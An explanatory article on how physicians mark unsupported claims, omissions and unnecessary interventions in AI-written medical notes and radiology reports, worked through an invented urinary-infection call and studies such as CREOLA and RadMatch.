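# Physician review of AI-generated medical reports: marking unsupported claims, omissions and unnecessary interventions

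## What physicians review and what they mark

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft a lot of medical text, including notes of office visits, summaries of hospital stays, suggested diagnoses and treatment plans. Here, "AI-generated report" means any such text. Developers generally expect a physician to read the draft, correct it and take responsibility for it. To measure how often the drafts contain errors, researchers also ask physicians to read them and mark the errors, following written instructions. Reviewers, who may be physicians or other clinicians, look for unsupported statements, necessary things that are missing, and tests or treatments the patient does not need.

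In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 30 percent of the 1,692 respondents reported using AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28 percent used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Only 17 percent reported using it to help with diagnosis, but that figure probably understates how often AI influences clinical decisions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, describes how 950,000 American clinicians used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions. Of their queries, 51.9 percent concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment, and 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis.

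### Restating and proposing

Some AI-generated reports restate a source. The clearest example is the visit note. An ambient scribe, which is software that listens to the conversation between physician and patient, produces a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a note for the chart. A discharge summary similarly condenses the record of a hospital stay. The source record is the transcript, chart or case description from which the model wrote the report. Reviewers can check the report against it and return to the same passage when they disagree. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors used a marking platform called CREOLA to check each sentence of AI-written notes of primary care consultations for evidence in the transcript.

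Other reports propose something new, such as a diagnosis or a plan. A transcript cannot establish that a patient needs a scan, for example. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out in *First, do NOHARM* that medical decisions weigh benefit against harm, and that the balance depends on the patient's preferences, how much uncertainty is tolerable and what the health system can provide. Two good physicians can therefore read the same chart and reasonably recommend different care.

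Reviewers judge a report against a reference standard. For a restatement, that standard is mostly the source record. For a proposal, researchers have to build a standard or borrow one. Wu and colleagues built theirs from real messages in which generalist physicians had asked specialists for advice. They listed 4,249 actions that a physician might plausibly take in those cases and collected three expert ratings of each on a scale of appropriateness. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked three physicians about each patient and took the majority's answer as correct. The patient's later course can also settle some questions, such as whether a suggested diagnosis was right, but only if somebody follows the patient up.

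Clinical guidelines are an obvious standard for reviewing a plan, but reviewers who apply them strictly may mark a sensible decision to wait as a failing. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that nine primary care physicians working without AI achieved only 50.5 percent adherence to guidelines, mostly because they left things out. Few of their proposals were unsafe. In ordinary practice, physicians spread tests over several visits and hold back those that rarely find anything, whereas a model can easily list every test in the textbook.

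### An invented case

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A 34-year-old woman telephones her clinic. For two days it has burned when she urinates, and she is going more often than usual. The physician on the line asks about fever, back pain, vaginal discharge, pregnancy and earlier urinary infections, and she answers no to each. She mentions that she is allergic to penicillin. The physician promises her a prescription for an antibiotic and does not name a diagnosis. A language model then drafts a report from the transcript, and the clinic has set it up to add recommendations of its own:

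> The patient has had burning and frequent urination for two days. She has no fever, back pain or vaginal discharge, is not pregnant and has had no earlier infections. Her abdomen is soft on examination. My impression is an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. I recommend a short course of antibiotics and a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis.

It reads well. It also contains three errors, and a reviewer has to do a different kind of work to find each one.

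The third sentence is an unsupported claim, meaning a statement in the report that neither its source record nor the medical evidence supports. The reviewer looks for support in the transcript and finds none, because nobody can feel an abdomen over the telephone. The woman's abdomen may well have been soft, but the reviewer marks the sentence because the model had no grounds for it. The next physician to open the chart will think a colleague observed it.

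Commercial ambient scribes can document physical examinations that never took place. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three of these products, and two of them wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, yet the note included an examination section describing the patient's rash.

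The fourth sentence is harder to judge. Nobody on the telephone mentioned an infection, so a reviewer who accepts only what somebody said would mark the impression as unsupported too, but most physicians would accept it. According to *Acute Uncomplicated UTIs in Adults* (2024), a review in *American Family Physician*, a woman's report of typical symptoms without vaginal discharge is accurate enough to diagnose an uncomplicated infection with no further testing. A note that looks like pure restatement usually contains some inference, so the number of claims marked unsupported depends heavily on how much inference the reviewer allows. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a language model check the claims in visit notes from 100 transcripts under two sets of instructions. When the instructions allowed only what the transcript explicitly stated,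 the model flagged 35.2 percent of claims on average. When they allowed paraphrase and reasonable medical inference, and the researchers also supplied reference material on medical terms and drugs, the figure fell to 9.1 percent, close to the 10.4 percent that human annotators marked. The team works for Augnito, a vendor with an interest in the lower figure, but both figures come from the same notes.

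Many studies call an unsupported claim a hallucination, but they define the word differently. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, apply it to any misleading medical content that a model generates. The protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, extends it to recommendations that depart from guidelines. Under that definition, the CT scan in the invented report could be a hallucination. Separating unsupported claims from such recommendations is clearer, since a reviewer cannot find the problem with the scan by looking for its source.

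The second error is the missing penicillin allergy. An omission is a fact or action that the report should contain but does not. The reviewer has no sentence to check, so even repeated readings of the report may not reveal the gap. To find it, the reviewer has to start from the transcript and ask whether the report needs each fact and whether it includes it. The source record is again the reference standard, but it is not enough on its own, because a good note leaves out most of a conversation. Deciding what a writer can safely drop takes clinical judgment, as *For the record* observes in its review of AI scribes.

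The judgment is easy in this case because one antibiotic for this infection, pivmecillinam, is a penicillin, and Diletti-Swenson and Feng (2026) warn against giving it to patients who have had serious reactions to penicillins. A colleague who writes the prescription from the report alone would not know to ask how serious this woman's reaction had been. The largest group of errors that Fox and colleagues found concerned allergies and medication lists. In one example, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.

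A report can omit an action as well as a fact. If the model had left out the antibiotic, the reviewer could have caught this from the transcript, because the physician promised it. If the physician had forgotten it too, the reviewer would have needed a guideline or an expert's opinion to notice the omission.

The remaining error, the CT scan, is an unnecessary intervention, meaning a recommended test, drug, procedure or referral whose expected benefit to this patient does not outweigh its expected harm or burden. The reviewer can't judge the scan by searching the transcript, because the model was supposed to add recommendations of its own. The reviewer has to ask what the scan could reveal, how likely that is, and what the woman would undergo to find out. In the American College of Radiology's *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Recurrent Lower Urinary Tract Infections in Females* (2020), an expert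 panel rated CT "usually not appropriate" even for women with recurrent uncomplicated infections, since most of them have normal urinary tracts. In their 2026 update, Ward, Allen and colleagues again advise against routine imaging for these women because it finds so little. This is the caller's first such infection, so the case for scanning her is even weaker, and a CT scan would expose her to radiation. Meddings and colleagues consider it appropriate to treat women with new, classic symptoms and no risk factors for antibiotic resistance without any test or visit, according to a summary of their 2026 guide by epocrates, a medical reference service.

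The same sentence could be right for another patient. If the woman had a history of kidney stones, or if her infections returned within two weeks of treatment, the College's panel would treat her case as potentially complicated, and imaging might be justified. The reference standard for an unnecessary intervention therefore has to be a guideline or an expert panel's judgment applied to the particular patient.

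An error of commission is a recommendation to do something that should not be done. These errors include unnecessary interventions as well as plainly dangerous advice, such as penicillin for this caller. Gourabathina and colleagues asked five language models and a group of physicians yes-or-no questions about whether a patient could manage at home, needed to be seen, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unneeded care more often than the physicians did. The five included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are old as of late 2026, so the size of the gap may be different for current systems.

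Which mark applies depends partly on what the clinic asked for. If it had wanted only a note of the call, the line about the CT scan would record a plan the physician never made, and a reviewer would mark it as an unsupported claim. Even under the more permissive of the two rules that Vachhani and colleagues tried, reviewers must mark any test that nobody mentioned. Reviewers therefore need to know a report's purpose before they start.

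### Marking errors, rating documents and counting

Reviewers can rate a whole document on a scale instead of marking errors. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), five oncologists scored a mix of 158 AI-written treatment plans and 79 by oncologists, without knowing which were which. They rated the plans from 1 to 5 for correctness, currency, safety, readability and completeness. For visit notes, reviewers usually use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which has several versions. Physicians and psychologists used one version in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, and rated AI-written notes highly for comprehensibility and usefulness but somewhat lower for thoroughness and accuracy.

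Ratings are quick and capture qualities, such as good organization, that a list of errors leaves out. However, they don't show where a fault is or what kind it is. The invented report might well earn a 4 for readability and a 3 for completeness, and nobody reading the 3 could tell that an allergy was missing. Marking produces a list of specific sentences, omissions and recommendations that somebody can correct or dispute. A review can also use both methods. On the AIM-HEALTH form, the treating physician rates the quality of the document and lists its errors. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians looked for four types of error in 356 notes and graded how much harm each error could do.

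An error rate depends on what the number of errors is divided by. The invented report has five sentences, one of which makes an unsupported claim, so the claim affects 20 percent of sentences and 100 percent of reports. One of its two recommendations is unnecessary, which gives a rate of 50 percent. None of these denominators naturally suits the omission, because the omitted fact is not in the report. A researcher might divide omissions by the number of facts that the report needed, or by the number of sentences in the telephone call.

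Asgari and colleagues took the second approach. Their reviewers found unsupported claims in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47 percent) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent). The omission rate was a little over twice the rate of unsupported claims, but the number of omissions was about nine times as high. These ratios differ because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. Across the study's 450 notes, there were about 0.4 sentences with an unsupported claim and 3.8 omitted sentences per note. Physicians who have many notes to sign would probably find these per-note figures more useful.

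Error rates can be reported as the average number of errors per note or as the share of notes with any error. Fox and colleagues, who used a panel of AI models to verify candidate errors, reported 618 findings in 565 notes, or 1.09 per note. Only 31.3 percent of the notes contained any finding, and the worst had 18. Some findings were the same mistake found in more than one search. Under one grouping, the 618 findings represented about 265 distinct errors, which would lower the average to roughly one error for every two notes without changing the 31.3 percent.

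## A marking protocol, step by step

A reviewer finds the unsupported soft abdomen in the invented report by tracing the report's statements back to the transcript, and finds the missing allergy by checking whether the report includes what is in the transcript. Asgari and colleagues built both checks into their marking platform, CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI). They all worked for Tortus AI and used the platform to improve the company's note-writing software. Their article covers the whole procedure, from recruiting doctors to scoring the harm an error could do, so it serves as a worked example.

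### Recruiting and training the reviewers

Fifty doctors registered through the platform and marked the notes. At first the study team taught them one at a time. As more doctors joined, the team developed a short online course and a questionnaire that doctors had to answer correctly before they could mark notes. Such a questionnaire checks whether a doctor has understood the instructions, but measuring how many errors the doctor will catch would take a trial on notes with known errors.

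The doctors earned £5 per note. The average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript 110, so each payment covered about 139 sentences. Two doctors reviewed each note, for a total of 900 reviews, or an average of 18 per doctor.

The transcripts came almost entirely from PriMock, a public collection of mock primary care consultations. The team ran 18 experiments, most of which tested a prompt or sequence of processing steps on 25 transcripts. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the 450 notes. Each revised prompt had to run on the same transcripts as the prompt it was meant to improve on, so the 450 notes describe far fewer than 450 conversations.

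### Two passes over each note

In the pass from note to transcript, the reviewer decides, for each sentence of the note, whether the transcript contains evidence for it. The platform highlights the closest matches in the transcript in yellow. If the reviewer finds no evidence, the sentence counts as an unsupported claim, and the reviewer explains the decision in free text.

The highlighting saves the reviewer from searching through 110 sentences, but it could also narrow what they read. Support for a sentence may be spread over several answers. In the invented call, the evidence for a urinary infection is in the caller's symptoms and her denials of discharge and back pain, and no single line of the transcript resembles the report's impression.

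The reviewer also checks the transcript against the note, deciding whether each transcript sentence is clinically relevant and, if so, whether the note includes it. The reviewer ignores a greeting but marks the caller's remark about penicillin as an omission, because it is relevant and missing from the note.

Reviewers label an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. The missing allergy is clearly major, since it bears on the choice of antibiotic. The reported finding of a soft abdomen is harder to label. One reviewer might call it minor because the treatment of a simple urinary infection doesn't depend on it. Another might call it major because a colleague who sees the woman the next day with abdominal pain could rely on an examination that never happened.

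When the two reviewers disagreed, a clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided, a step called adjudication. Senior clinicians at the company also reviewed the annotations, so people with a stake in the result made the final decision on each error. The article gives no figure for how often the two doctors agreed beforehand, such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so readers can't tell how much of the final count reflects the recruited doctors' judgment and how much the company's.

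### Sorting the errors

Reviewers sorted unsupported sentences into four types. The examples here apply the definitions to the invented call.

| Type | What the model did | How it might look in the invented report | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wrote something with no evidence in the transcript | "Her abdomen is soft on examination" | 82 |
| Negation | Contradicted a clinically relevant fact | A line stating that she has no allergies | 56 |
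| Contextual | Mixed in an unrelated topic | Her daughter's fever, mentioned in passing, listed among her own symptoms | 33 |
| Causality | Supplied a cause without explicit support | The impression of a urinary tract infection, on a strict reading | 20 |

Asgari and colleagues considered negations the most worrying type. These appeared mostly in the plan and contradicted what the doctor or patient had said, and a later reader who has only the note can't tell which version is true. A reviewer can also count one negation as two errors. If the report had stated that the caller had no allergies, the reviewer could mark that sentence as unsupported and the caller's remark about penicillin as omitted.

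The team sorted omissions into three groups by the part of the consultation they came from: the current problem, the patient's background (past illnesses, medication, allergies, family and social history), and explanations and plans. The caller's allergy belongs to the background group.

CREOLA has no category for the unnecessary CT scan. Reviewers could mark it only as a fabrication, because nobody mentioned a scan on the call.

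### The risk grid

The major or minor label is a quick way to sort errors. For errors labeled major, the team also estimated risk on a grid adapted from safety assessments of medical devices. The grid combines the likelihood of the error, in five steps from very low to very high, with its consequence, rated minor, significant, considerable, major or catastrophic. Each combination has a risk score. Two authors scored the errors.

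The consequence depends on the injury and on how many people suffer it. The death of one patient is "major" and the death of several is "catastrophic". A severe injury from which one patient should soon recover is "considerable". The protocol therefore uses "major" as a label for anything that could change management, but on the grid for something close to a death. If the caller had a severe reaction to pivmecillinam and recovered, omitting her allergy would be "major" by label and "considerable" on the grid.

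An error is rated very likely if it appears in more than 90 percent of notes, of medium likelihood if it appears in 10 to 60 percent, and very unlikely if it appears in fewer than 1 percent. These ratings are hard to apply to 25 notes. A single affected note is 4 percent, so an error can count as very unlikely only if nobody found it. Even then, the data would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The rating also reflects how often the error appears in the text, not how often it injures a patient. A missing allergy harms the patient only if somebody prescribes the wrong drug and she reacts to it.

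### The results, counted several ways

Unsupported sentences were much more likely than omissions to be major errors, but there were far more major omissions than major unsupported sentences. The table shows the major errors alongside the overall totals and rates.

| | Unsupported note sentences | Omitted transcript sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked | 191 | 1,712 |
| Share of all sentences checked | 1.47% of 12,999 | 3.45% of 49,590 |
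| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major share of errors marked | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors as a share of sentences checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported sentences are more likely to lead to harm than omissions, because 44 percent of unsupported sentences were major, against 16.7 percent of omissions. That is true when comparing one error of each kind. But a physician signing notes would meet a major unsupported sentence in about one note in five, and roughly two major omissions in every three notes. Major errors of the two kinds would appear equally common as a share of sentences, because omissions are counted against the transcript, which is much longer than the note.

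Of the major omissions, 55 percent concerned the current problem, 35 percent the patient's background and 10 percent explanations and plans. About 100 concerned background, more than the total number of major unsupported sentences.

The omission count is a count of transcript sentences, not facts. If a patient mentions a symptom twice, or answers a doctor's question about it, two or three sentences may contain the same fact. If the note omits that fact, the reviewer may mark each sentence. The number of missing facts per note could therefore be well below 3.8.

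The overall rates also mix different kinds of notes. In one of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Another began with a deliberately faulty note, to test whether a second call to the model could repair it. In a third, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The notes from this third experiment contained 54 unsupported sentences, 25 of them major, compared with nine from a simpler prompt. It produced about 6 percent of the study's notes but 28 percent of its unsupported sentences. The 1.47 percent is an average over good and bad designs, and doesn't estimate the error rate of any product.

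The better designs did considerably better than average. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 over 25 notes after one prompt was revised to tell the model, among other changes, always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. Another design ended with no major omissions, 54 minor ones (2.2 per note) and three unsupported sentences. However, the team adjusted these prompts after seeing the errors they made on the same conversations, so the prompts may perform worse on new ones.

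The CREOLA study also says that its best notes contained fewer errors than people make. That claim relies on earlier work by Francesco Moramarco's team, in which different reviewers counted one error and four omissions per note written by clinicians. In the CREOLA study's own comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more unsupported sentences than the model's but fewer omissions. These results are also dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old as of late 2026. The protocol is still usable because its two passes don't depend on which model wrote the note.

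### How radiologists mark imaging reports

Radiologists who check AI-written reports of X-rays and scans use different categories, which date from the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023). Six board-certified radiologists saw the original report of a chest X-ray with four other reports beneath it in random order, for each of 50 X-ray studies. They counted the errors in each of the four, using the original as the reference standard, and did not know where the reports had come from. The errors fell into six categories:

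- a false finding
- a missed finding
- a finding in the wrong location
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier image that the original does not make
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier image

The radiologists also recorded whether each error was clinically significant.

Yu and colleagues took the four reports from an archive of real reports, choosing the ones that automatic scoring methods rated most similar to the original. No language model wrote them, so the errors the radiologists counted were differences between one patient's report and another's. They chose close matches because radiologists can identify individual errors in them, whereas two unrelated reports differ almost everywhere. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to reports that are much further from the original.

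The location and severity categories are the main difference from CREOLA. If a report places fluid beside the right lung when it is beside the left, the radiologist marks one location error. CREOLA has no category for a fact that is present but partly wrong, so a reviewer would have to mark the sentence as unsupported and might also mark the correct fact as omitted. However, CREOLA ties each error to a sentence. The radiologists in the 2023 study recorded only how many errors of each kind they found, so someone who disputed a count could not look up the sentence behind it.

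Later researchers reused the six categories, often in instructions for model judges, which are language models that score reports in place of physicians. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such judge, GREEN, which list the same categories in slightly different words. They also tell the model to "evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports", which is hard to reconcile with the categories for false and missed findings. *CRIMSON* (2026), a scoring method, has categories for false findings and missing findings, and it groups errors in location, severity, measurements and several other properties as attribute errors. An attribute error adds to the score only if it could change the patient's care, so naming the wrong lung counts but calling a "small" abnormality "tiny" does not.

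Radiologists have since applied versions of the scheme to text written by models. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed chest X-ray reports from four AI systems. They had the X-ray itself, any earlier X-ray and the reason for the examination, so their own reading of the images was the reference standard. The table gives the average number of clinically significant errors per report in the two categories that the team analyzed in detail.

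| System | False findings | Missed findings |
|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| MedVersa | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedGemma | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR is the team's own model, which is a reason for some caution about its first place. But every system, regardless of rank, missed two to three times as many significant findings as it invented. In the CREOLA study, major omissions outnumbered major unsupported sentences by 3.4 to one. The two studies used different kinds of document, models and reference standards, so their agreement is some evidence that important omissions are more common than important inventions in this kind of drafting.

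*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to chest and abdominal CT reports, which are longer and contain more measurements. A language model rewrote 100 real reports in three versions each and planted up to seven errors per version. Four radiologists checked the versions against the originals, two to each version, without knowing what had been planted. They recorded the category, significance and line of each error, so nearly every mark can be traced to its place in the report, unlike in the 2023 dataset. The team also added categories for measurements, for how an abnormality is characterized and for certainty, such as turning a possible diagnosis into a definite one.

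In 600 readings, the radiologists logged 1,582 errors, of which 57 percent were false findings, 14 percent were errors of certainty and 9 percent were missed findings. This reverses the pattern in the X-ray study, but it is little evidence of what AI systems get wrong on their own, because the team chose which errors to plant. More importantly, the radiologists rated only 29 percent of the errors clinically significant, although the team had intended every planted error to be.

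### Sentences, claims and findings

Each protocol needs a unit of text for reviewers to judge as right or wrong. CREOLA uses the sentence because software can split a document into sentences and reviewers don't have to argue about where one ends. But a sentence can contain several claims. The second sentence of the invented report contains five denials, of fever, back pain, discharge, pregnancy and earlier infections. If the model had made up three of them, the reviewer would still mark only one unsupported sentence.

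A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself, and is a smaller unit than a sentence. The invented five-sentence report contains about 12 claims, counting the two-day duration separately from the symptoms. One unsupported claim is about 8 percent of the report, while one unsupported sentence is 20 percent. Reviewers who count claims can record each fault, but they first have to agree on how to divide the text.

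The number of sentences in a note can also depend on its style. The prompts in the CREOLA experiments changed the style of the notes as well as their accuracy, and one told the model to use "bullet points and single words, not sentences". A note in that style may have more or fewer units than a prose note with the same content, so comparing prompts by errors per sentence could mislead. Comparing them by errors per note is safer.

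For imaging, Corbière and colleagues count findings, which they define as the smallest pieces of a report that can have a clinical consequence. Examples are "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) and "small left pleural effusion" (a little fluid around the left lung). They illustrate the counting with a scan ordered to look for a blood clot in the lungs. The original report states that there is no clot, and describes moderate fluid in the lungs, moderate fluid around both lungs, a mildly enlarged heart and stable wear in the spine. The draft describes the heart correctly, but it adds a pneumonia, states that there is no fluid in the lungs, calls the fluid around the right lung small, describes the spine as worsening and never mentions a clot.

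A reviewer checking the draft sentence by sentence against the original would find something wrong in four of its five sentences. Checking the original against the draft would add two omissions, the clot and the fluid in the lungs, for a total of six marks. Corbière and colleagues pair each finding in the draft with its counterpart in the original before counting, so the reversal about the fluid in the lungs counts once. They count three significant errors: the invented pneumonia, that reversal and the missing statement about the clot. The size of the fluid on the right is a partial match, and the wear in the spine is too trivial to affect care. The missing statement about the clot is the most serious error, even though it reports something normal, because it answers the question the scan was meant to settle.

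Without such rules, radiologists can put the same kind of mistake in different categories. One radiologist in the study by Liu and colleagues marked "No pneumothorax" in a draft as a false finding. Another reviewer could reasonably have marked it as a missed pneumothorax, which would have changed the totals for both false and missed findings.

Marking a report in small units can make the error count more precise, but it can also inflate it. RadMatch is software that applies these pairing rules automatically. Corbière and colleagues examined the 20 pairs of X-ray reports on which its count of significant errors differed most from the radiologists' count. RadMatch counted too many errors in 11 pairs, in four of them mainly because it had split one clinical judgment into several findings and scored each.

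The choice of unit also helps explain why published error rates for similar documents can differ widely. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists reviewed reports sentence by sentence. They counted an omission only when an entire sentence was missing, and treated a missing detail, such as the size of an abnormality, as a fault in an existing sentence. They found 0.29 errors per AI-written report and 0.22 per radiologist-written report. In the study by Liu and colleagues, radiologists found between 2.5 and 3.3 errors per report for the four AI systems, roughly ten times as many. The models and patients also differed, so the unit can't explain the whole gap. The 2025 study's comparison of AI with radiologists avoids much of this difficulty because the same rules applied to both sets of reports. It found that 12.7 percent of the AI-written reports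 were missing at least one necessary sentence, against 8.0 percent of the radiologists' reports.

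## Unsupported claims

Published hallucination rates depend on how researchers define "hallucination" and on the unit they count. Researchers have used the word for at least four kinds of error, and a reviewer has to consult something different to recognize each one. The table illustrates them with sentences a model might write about the invented telephone call.

| Kind of error | Example | What the reviewer checks |
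|---|---|---|
| Absent from the source | "Her abdomen is soft on examination" | The transcript, which contains no examination |
| Contradicts the source | "She has no drug allergies" | The transcript, in which she reports one |
| False about medicine | "Pivmecillinam is not a penicillin" | A drug reference |
| Departs from guidelines | "I recommend a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis" | A guideline, applied to this patient |

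The statements that the abdomen was soft and that the patient denied an allergy are unsupported claims, as is the mistake about pivmecillinam. The proposed CT scan is an unnecessary intervention instead, because a proposal can be unwise but not false.

### What a merged definition does to the rate

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, asked seven language models for treatment decisions on 80 cases from a cardiothoracic surgery department in Guangzhou, China. Two surgeons, who did not know which model had written which answer, checked the answers for hallucinations, defined as recommendations or reasons that are inconsistent with current guidelines or contradict the case data. Under that definition, a surgeon would count the denied allergy and the CT scan as hallucinations but not the soft abdomen, which no guideline rules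 out and nothing in the call contradicts. However, the article also describes the surgeons as looking for statements "not supported by the case information", which would include the soft abdomen.

The surgeons found at least one hallucination in 6 percent of cases for OpenAI's o1, the best model on this measure, and in 31 percent for the worst. Readers can't tell how many of these cases contained an invented fact and how many contained a plan that departed from a guideline. The distinction matters because the team chose cases with "conflicting or uncertain therapeutic pathways", where departing from a guideline may be appropriate.

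Other studies merge the categories differently. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* defines a hallucination as any text that is factually incorrect, misleading or fabricated but presented as true. Of the staff who answered its survey, 47 percent reported seeing hallucinations, which included drugs, allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. This is a percentage of people, so it does not show how many notes were wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* sorts physicians' comments on 208 chart summaries and uses a single code for "hallucination or erroneous information". The code would cover both a drug the patient never took and a drug the patient does take, listed with the wrong dose.

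*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) counted inaccurate versions of real information separately from hallucinations. Of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 10 percent contained the former and 42 percent the latter. Counting only facts that the model got wrong would have given a rate of 10 percent, while a single code for both errors would have given between 42 and 52 percent, depending on how often both occurred in the same summary. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same spread could appear with any model.

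### Supported, contradicted or not addressed

If reviewers decide only whether the source supports a statement, the soft abdomen and the denied allergy receive the same mark. A three-way label separates them. Reviewers mark a statement as supported if the source states or clearly implies it, contradicted if the source contains something incompatible with it, and not addressed if the source has no information about it. Computer scientists use the same three labels to train software to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

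The correction depends on the label. Anyone with the transcript can correct the denied allergy, but only the physician who took the call can say whether a statement the transcript doesn't address has any basis. Such a statement may turn out to be true.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, built a protocol around this distinction, with separate labels for unsupported, contradicted and incorrect facts. It divides unsupported facts, the most common kind, into nine subtypes. Two sixth-year medical students used it to mark 200 summaries written for patients leaving the hospital, half by doctors and half by models. They checked each summary only against the section of the hospital record that described the patient's stay. They accepted general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, even if that section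 did not mention it. They worked separately, then resolved their differences by discussion. The marking took each student 70 hours, or about 21 minutes per summary, although the team had chosen patients for their short records.

A reviewer also needs a label for partial support, because a source may back only some of the details in a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 language models 222 questions based on four guidelines about heart disease and diabetes, and told them to follow every claim with an exact quotation from the guidelines. A model judge then decided whether each quotation fully supported, partially supported, did not support or contradicted the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

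Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. GPT-5 mini had the highest figure of any model, 78.3 percent. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the starting date. Most of the model's claims that were not fully supported contained additions like this one. In 40 claims it overstated the strength of a recommendation, in nine it extended a recommendation to too many patients, and in five it turned an association into a cause.

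Exact quotations gave no backing to 2.3 percent of Claude Opus 5's claims and less than full backing to 62.9 percent. Both figures describe the same answers, so a study that reports a rate of unsupported claims has to explain how it treated partial support. When the judge searched all the guideline sections that the model had read, instead of only the passages the model had quoted, the share of fully backed claims rose to 85.1 percent. Most of the missing support was therefore in the guidelines, but the quotations were too short to include it. Zhang and colleagues also note that an unbacked claim can be clinically correct, and that a fully backed one can be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

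### Sorting hallucinations by cause

Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content as a hallucination and divide hallucinations into 12 types in five groups: wrong facts, reliance on old sources, false associations, gaps in reasoning, and invented research or procedures. For example, recommending a nonexistent drug is a wrong fact, and quoting an obsolete blood pressure guideline is reliance on an old source.

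The scheme helps developers because it suggests why a model went wrong and what might prevent the error. It is harder for reviewers to apply because they see only the text. A reviewer can establish that a recommendation is out of date but usually can't tell whether a missed diagnosis came from biased training data or poor reasoning. The types also overlap. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin, to a patient whose chart lists a severe penicillin allergy. They classify this as conflicting with the model's input, but it also fits their type for inappropriate treatment plans.

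Physicians marked errors in the models' answers about published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put the events of a case in order, interpret its laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The physicians read each answer beside the case, highlighted any passage they considered a hallucination, and chose its type and risk level from menus. A saved annotation has the label "Contradicted Fact", which suggests that they used a simpler list that Kim and colleagues adapted from Hegselmann's protocol, rather than the 12 types. That would be sensible, since a physician can tell whether a passage contradicts the case by reading the case.

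The word "hallucination" fits the diagnosis task less well. A model can report every fact in a case correctly and still suggest the wrong disease. Calling that a hallucination counts a mistake in judgment together with invented findings, even though nothing in the case record may contradict the suggestion until the final diagnosis.

### Four hard cases

Reviewers first have to decide how much inference to accept. Kim and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which a chart recorded that a patient with chest pain denied having edema (swelling caused by fluid), and the model's summary stated that she denied leg swelling. In the example, "leg swelling" is labeled a hallucination because edema can affect any part of the body. That is strictly correct, but many reviewers would accept the paraphrase because the chart listed edema beside other symptoms of heart failure, where clinicians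 usually mean leg swelling.

The urinary infection in the invented report is a bigger inference. The diagnosis is reasonable, but the report presents it as the physician's own, with the words "My impression is", when the physician never named a diagnosis. A reviewer could agree with the diagnosis and still mark the attribution as unsupported. A medical officer in the ambient scribe trial also complained that the software had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Because the physician signs the note, there is a good case for a strict rule about diagnoses, even if reviewers allow ordinary paraphrase.

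A claim can be true even if the record doesn't support it. Suppose the woman had come to the clinic, and the physician had pressed on her abdomen without commenting on it. A recording would not capture the examination, so a note that reported a soft abdomen would be correct only by chance. A reviewer with only the transcript should still mark the sentence as not addressed. The count of unsupported claims will therefore be higher than the count of false ones, and the physician who saw the patient can best tell which are false.

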